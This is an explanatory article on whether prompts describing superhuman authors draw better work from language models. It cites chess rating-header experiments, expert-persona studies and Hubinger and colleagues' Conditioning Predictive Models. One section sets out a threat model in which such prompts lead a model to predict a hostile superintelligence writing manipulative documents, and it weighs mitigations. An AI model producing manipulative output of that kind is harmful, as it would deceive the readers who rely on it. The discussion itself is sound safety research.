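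Sutskever reasoned that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it, which for human writing means people with thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things. A network that has learned how these characteristics shape what people write could then guess what someone with a new combination of them would write, including someone with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. Ousherovitch and Wang extended a cannon's known shots to a higher velocity in a similar way, and both extrapolations assume that a further increase has the same kind of effect as earlier ones. Sutskever thought the approach should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

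The argument's first condition is that networks generalise well. In November 2025, however, Sutskever told Patel that inadequate generalisation could help explain why models do better on tests than in real use, according to the transcript in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was discussing another kind of training, so he wasn't withdrawing the earlier argument, but his remark makes that condition harder to take for granted.

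Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, supported part of the case in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a writer can take more ability than the writer has. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the number to predict them, which is far harder. Similarly, an actor who guesses exactly which errors a character will make is less error-prone than the character.

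However, a model with superhuman ability may not show it when asked. The actor in Yudkowsky's example still performs the errors, and the model would likewise reproduce an ordinary author's mistakes whenever the prompt led it to predict such an author's writing.

Commenters on the essay also questioned how much of this ability training would produce. One objected that a network has limited capacity and will use it where a given amount reduces prediction error the most, which is rarely in factoring numbers or predicting someone's random mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that imitating text limits a model to the ability of the people who wrote it, and the commenter agreed that this claim is wrong.

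Another commenter described a case in which prediction gives convincing nonsense. A hash is a short code computed from a text, easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a document must give the hash first and the text after it. A program could choose the text, compute its hash and then print the hash before the text. The commenter expects a language model to print random characters that look like a hash, followed by unrelated text, because its training scores one piece of text at a time. Similarly, a model writing a proof in the style of a great mathematician could state an impressive theorem before it has any way of proving it.

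### The likeliest author of such a text

The case against starts from who writes sentences like "by the world's best mathematician". Mostly these are ordinary people who exaggerate, joke or write fiction. Suppose that in 1,000 training texts with such a claim, 999 come from ordinary authors and one from a leading mathematician. Suppose also that an ordinary author solves a certain kind of problem 1 percent of the time and the leading one 50 percent of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will solve

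0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 1.05%

of the problems. The description adds almost nothing.

The model solves more problems when the prompt contains better evidence. If the prompt also includes a detail, such as a journal's name, that is 1,000 times as common in the leading mathematician's texts as in the others, the two explanations become about equally likely. The model then solves about a quarter of the problems. More evidence of the same kind raises the figure towards 50 percent but never past it, because nobody in the data does better. Exceeding 50 percent would require the kind of extrapolation that Sutskever has in mind.

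In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues tried such a prompt on a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, the model wrote that no single solution exists and described in general terms what one would involve. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after a research group called the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, and outlined one. A document can have such a title without its contents being true. These were single attempts, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether the second was the model's best effort.

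They suggest ruling out parody and fiction with more observations, such as detailed reviews from other sources, signed statements by experts, or a web address and date for the document. This works best if the training texts carried genuine addresses and dates, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues with website names. Even then, the evidence can only make an excellent human author more likely.

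Giving a future date is another way to ask for better work, since research in 2050 should be more advanced than today's. Hubinger and colleagues found signs that GPT-3.5 treats such text as invented. Even when told to write from the future, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. When they asked a version of it whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It did so erratically, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. If a model treats a paper from 2050 as fiction, it will write what a novelist today would put in such a paper.

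A description can also be so unlikely that the best explanation is that someone typed it into a language model. The model might then continue with what people tend to add to their prompts, instead of answering.

### Rating headers in chess

Chess lets us compare the player a prompt describes with the play that results. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting, to Lichess. He gave it each game as a written record, with a header naming Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen as Black, rated 2800. No person had ever reached 2900, so White's rating was slightly above the human range.

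The model played well enough to beat Carlini, a casual player, but it was continuing a game record, not trying to win. He showed this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A player who wants to win would respond by developing pieces. The model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies, which Carlini attributes to people usually joining in the joke when they face the Bongcloud. The names and ratings in the header did not outweigh what the first moves implied about the game.

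He also tested the model on Lichess puzzles, in which the player must find a winning continuation from a given position. For each puzzle he gave the model either the moves of the real game or another legal sequence that led to the same board but included absurd moves, such as giving away a queen to a pawn. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences. It may have been predicting the play of weak players, or it may have lost track of the board. The first explanation is plausible because Karvonen's Chess-GPT classed players as weak after random opening moves.

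Carlini remarked that the ratings in the header mattered little but did not test this. *Debunking the Chessboard* tested it in games against reduced-strength Stockfish. One header described a game between Carlsen (2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812), and the other a game between made-up grandmasters rated 2737 and 2612. The paper also tested a chat version of GPT-4, with a prompt telling it that it was a "top international grand-master". The table counts a game with an illegal move as a loss.

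| Model | Strength described in the prompt | Strength measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2885 against 2812 | 1742 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2737 against 2612 | 1752 |
| GPT-4, chat version | "top international grand-master" | 1305 |

The model played equally well with either header, to within about 50 points. With the stronger header, it still played more than 1,100 points below the player named, and a player 1,100 points weaker should score less than one point in 500 games. By comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's strength from 1742 to 1519. Both headers named grandmasters, though, so the test doesn't show whether a header naming a beginner would have made the model play worse.

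The model's play as Black suggests that it did use the headers, both of which gave the result as a win for White. When it played Black, it often stopped and wrote "1-0", the notation for a White win, which the author counted as an illegal move. But Black was losing in nearly all of these games, so the model may have been responding to the position instead of the header.

*ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) did test low ratings, with a model trained specially on chess games and chess writing. The model is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT. The paper asked it for the next move at four stated levels and scored each move by how often it had led to a win in real games. Random moves score about 50.

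| Rating stated in the prompt | Average move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

Each figure has a margin of about 1 point, so changing the stated rating over a range of 2,000 points made no detectable difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned the average play of everyone in its data, even though the data covered many skill levels. If ratings that appear in the training data don't affect the model's play, a rating that doesn't appear there is unlikely to affect it either.

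The training data may be part of the reason. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's main training data included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. This filter removes most of the contrast between weak and strong play that gives a rating its meaning. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but if that model learned from similar games, it plays at about the level of the weakest players in them, whatever rating the header gives.

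A chess program can learn to follow written prompts if its training pairs them with games. Siu and Istead trained UniMaia on prompts built from more than 2,000 templates, filled in with the ratings, openings and time controls of real Lichess games. The model's move probabilities change fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rises. But small changes in wording can alter its play, especially for unusual prompts, and a request for a player stronger than any in the data would be unusual.

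Practical help with the task improves a general model's chess more reliably than praising its skill. Willison describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who gave GPT-4o three examples of correct replies and had it repeat all the moves so far before choosing its own. GPT-4o then played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, the best results without further training came from prompts that called the model a chess grandmaster and listed the legal moves. The list may explain these results, since it rules out illegal moves. One of the six best prompts called the model a "world-class chess engine", which is a request for superhuman play.

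Later models play chess better because they reason before they move. Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* in September 2025 that models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com. They were still far weaker than the grandmasters people had been naming in their prompts for two years.

### Expert personas

Many users start a question by giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles with four families of models on 2,410 factual questions, and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy.

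*Playing Pretend* (2025), by Basil and colleagues, tested six models on harder questions, which were graduate-level multiple choice in science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the question's subject made no significant difference to its accuracy, except for one of Google's models. Telling it that it was a layperson or a small child generally lowered it.

Personas can therefore make a model worse more easily than they can make it better. This makes sense if a chat model already answers as well as it can by default. Its developers have trained it to give good answers, so telling it to answer as an expert adds nothing new, while a toddler persona calls for worse answers. Jiao and colleagues found something similar in Maia-2, which kept its chess knowledge at low rating settings but used less of it. Neither study tested a persona better than every real expert, but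 if asking for a good physicist has no effect, asking for one better than any real physicist seems unlikely to help.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a model does respond to such descriptions, asking it for work that no human could produce leads it to predict an AI author. Their example is an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 most likely came from two exceptional people but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of proofs, programs and research papers, so a model that predicts the source of outstanding work will increasingly predict an AI.

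GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and added that it was by "an AI writer". When the line about the author came at the start, GPT-3.5 gave a person's name instead.

The danger they describe is that the predicted AI may be hostile. An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the idea that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and could fake any document it liked. Someone asks for a paper published this year that solves a problem people have a 1 in 10 chance of solving this year. The human explanation is then about 100 times as likely as the hostile one. If people have only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the hostile explanation is 100 times as likely, and the best prediction is whatever such an AI would publish in order to manipulate its readers. The request becomes unsafe roughly when

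probability that people produce the work < probability that a hostile AI already exists and could fake it.

Describing the author as human may not help, because a hostile AI could lie about that as well.

Asking for the work in stages runs into the same limit. If each stage has a 1 in 10 chance and the user feeds each result into the next request, five stages together have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer separate requests that don't build on one another. They also suggest training only on old text, or describing a world in which advanced AI is improbable, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. Each such detail makes the description less likely, though, which uses up some of the same margin.

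They think careful descriptions can safely reach the "max human" level, meaning anything that a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. That is far above what an average person produces, and it may include work that nobody has done. They expect that a request for anything better would almost inevitably lead the model to write as an AI author. They hope that work at the max human level would be enough to help make the next, stronger models safe.

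Their practical rule is to try a series of requests, each less likely than the one before, measure the quality of the output, and stop when it no longer improves. This applies to every label in this subject. They accept that an excessive request will often get a model's best output, but once quality stops improving, a more extreme request only adds risk.

### Objections and replies

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model can't write like a superintelligence if it isn't one, but they think the imitation could still be harmful. They compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. The comparison is fair, but human reviewers have a chance of catching an imitation limited to human ability.

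Some work is safe to use no matter who wrote it, because anyone can check it. A chess engine can check a move, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only such proofs from AI. They rejected this as a general solution because people want many things from AI that no program can verify. Accepting only verified proofs is still a strong safeguard within mathematics.

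The most serious objection is that people rarely use a pure predictor. Developers train chatbots further, often by rewarding answers that people like. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether this training only narrows down which author the model predicts, or makes it something other than a predictor. In the second case, neither their warning nor Sutskever's hope follows, because both depend on a model that predicts text by inferring who would have written it. The persona results fit either possibility, because a chatbot that answers equally well with and without "You are an expert" might be predicting the same author both times, or no author at all.

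### AI work as part of the range

When Sutskever and Hubinger and colleagues made their arguments in 2023, "better than any human" meant better than anything on record, except in a few fields such as chess. As of late 2026, it no longer does, because AI systems have produced published results, most clearly in mathematics, that people had tried and failed to reach. Models trained on the public record from now on will have those results in their training data.

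Requests for superhuman work in these areas therefore now fall within the range of the training data. The model can learn from examples of such work, as networks trained on engine evaluations learned to play chess far better than those trained on human games. The best wording changes too. "By the world's best mathematician" may now specify a lower level of skill than the name of an AI system would, just as a chess header naming Kasparov specifies a lower level than one naming Stockfish. An experimenter could compare these two headers using a model whose training data include engine games.

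Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that AI already produced most of the data for reinforcement learning, while people mainly supplied the judgements that trained the reward. As this training continues, the best examples in the data improve, as they did when the laundry-folding robots practised.

The change also affects the argument about hostile authors. In the invented example, a secret superintelligence was the most likely source of a solution that people had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding. If a known AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, that system becomes the most likely source, 100 times as likely as the next candidate. The risk remains, because whether the system's output is safe to predict depends on what the system is like. For a request beyond the best work of known AI systems, the original comparison applies again, with those systems in the place of people.

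Hubinger and colleagues considered one remedy, which was to remove AI-written text from the training data so that a model would learn never to predict an AI author. They doubted that anyone could remove all of it, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. The filter would now also remove some of the best examples.

Researchers could, however, run a version of the capped chess experiment with old text. They could train a model only on mathematics written before a certain year, ask it for papers dated to that year and papers dated ten or twenty years later, and check both sets for theorems that people went on to prove. If the model proves more of those theorems when asked for later dates, rather than just mentioning more recent years, the request has drawn out more skill than its training data contain. The main difficulty would be keeping later knowledge out of the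 training data, because web pages with old dates often contain text added afterwards.
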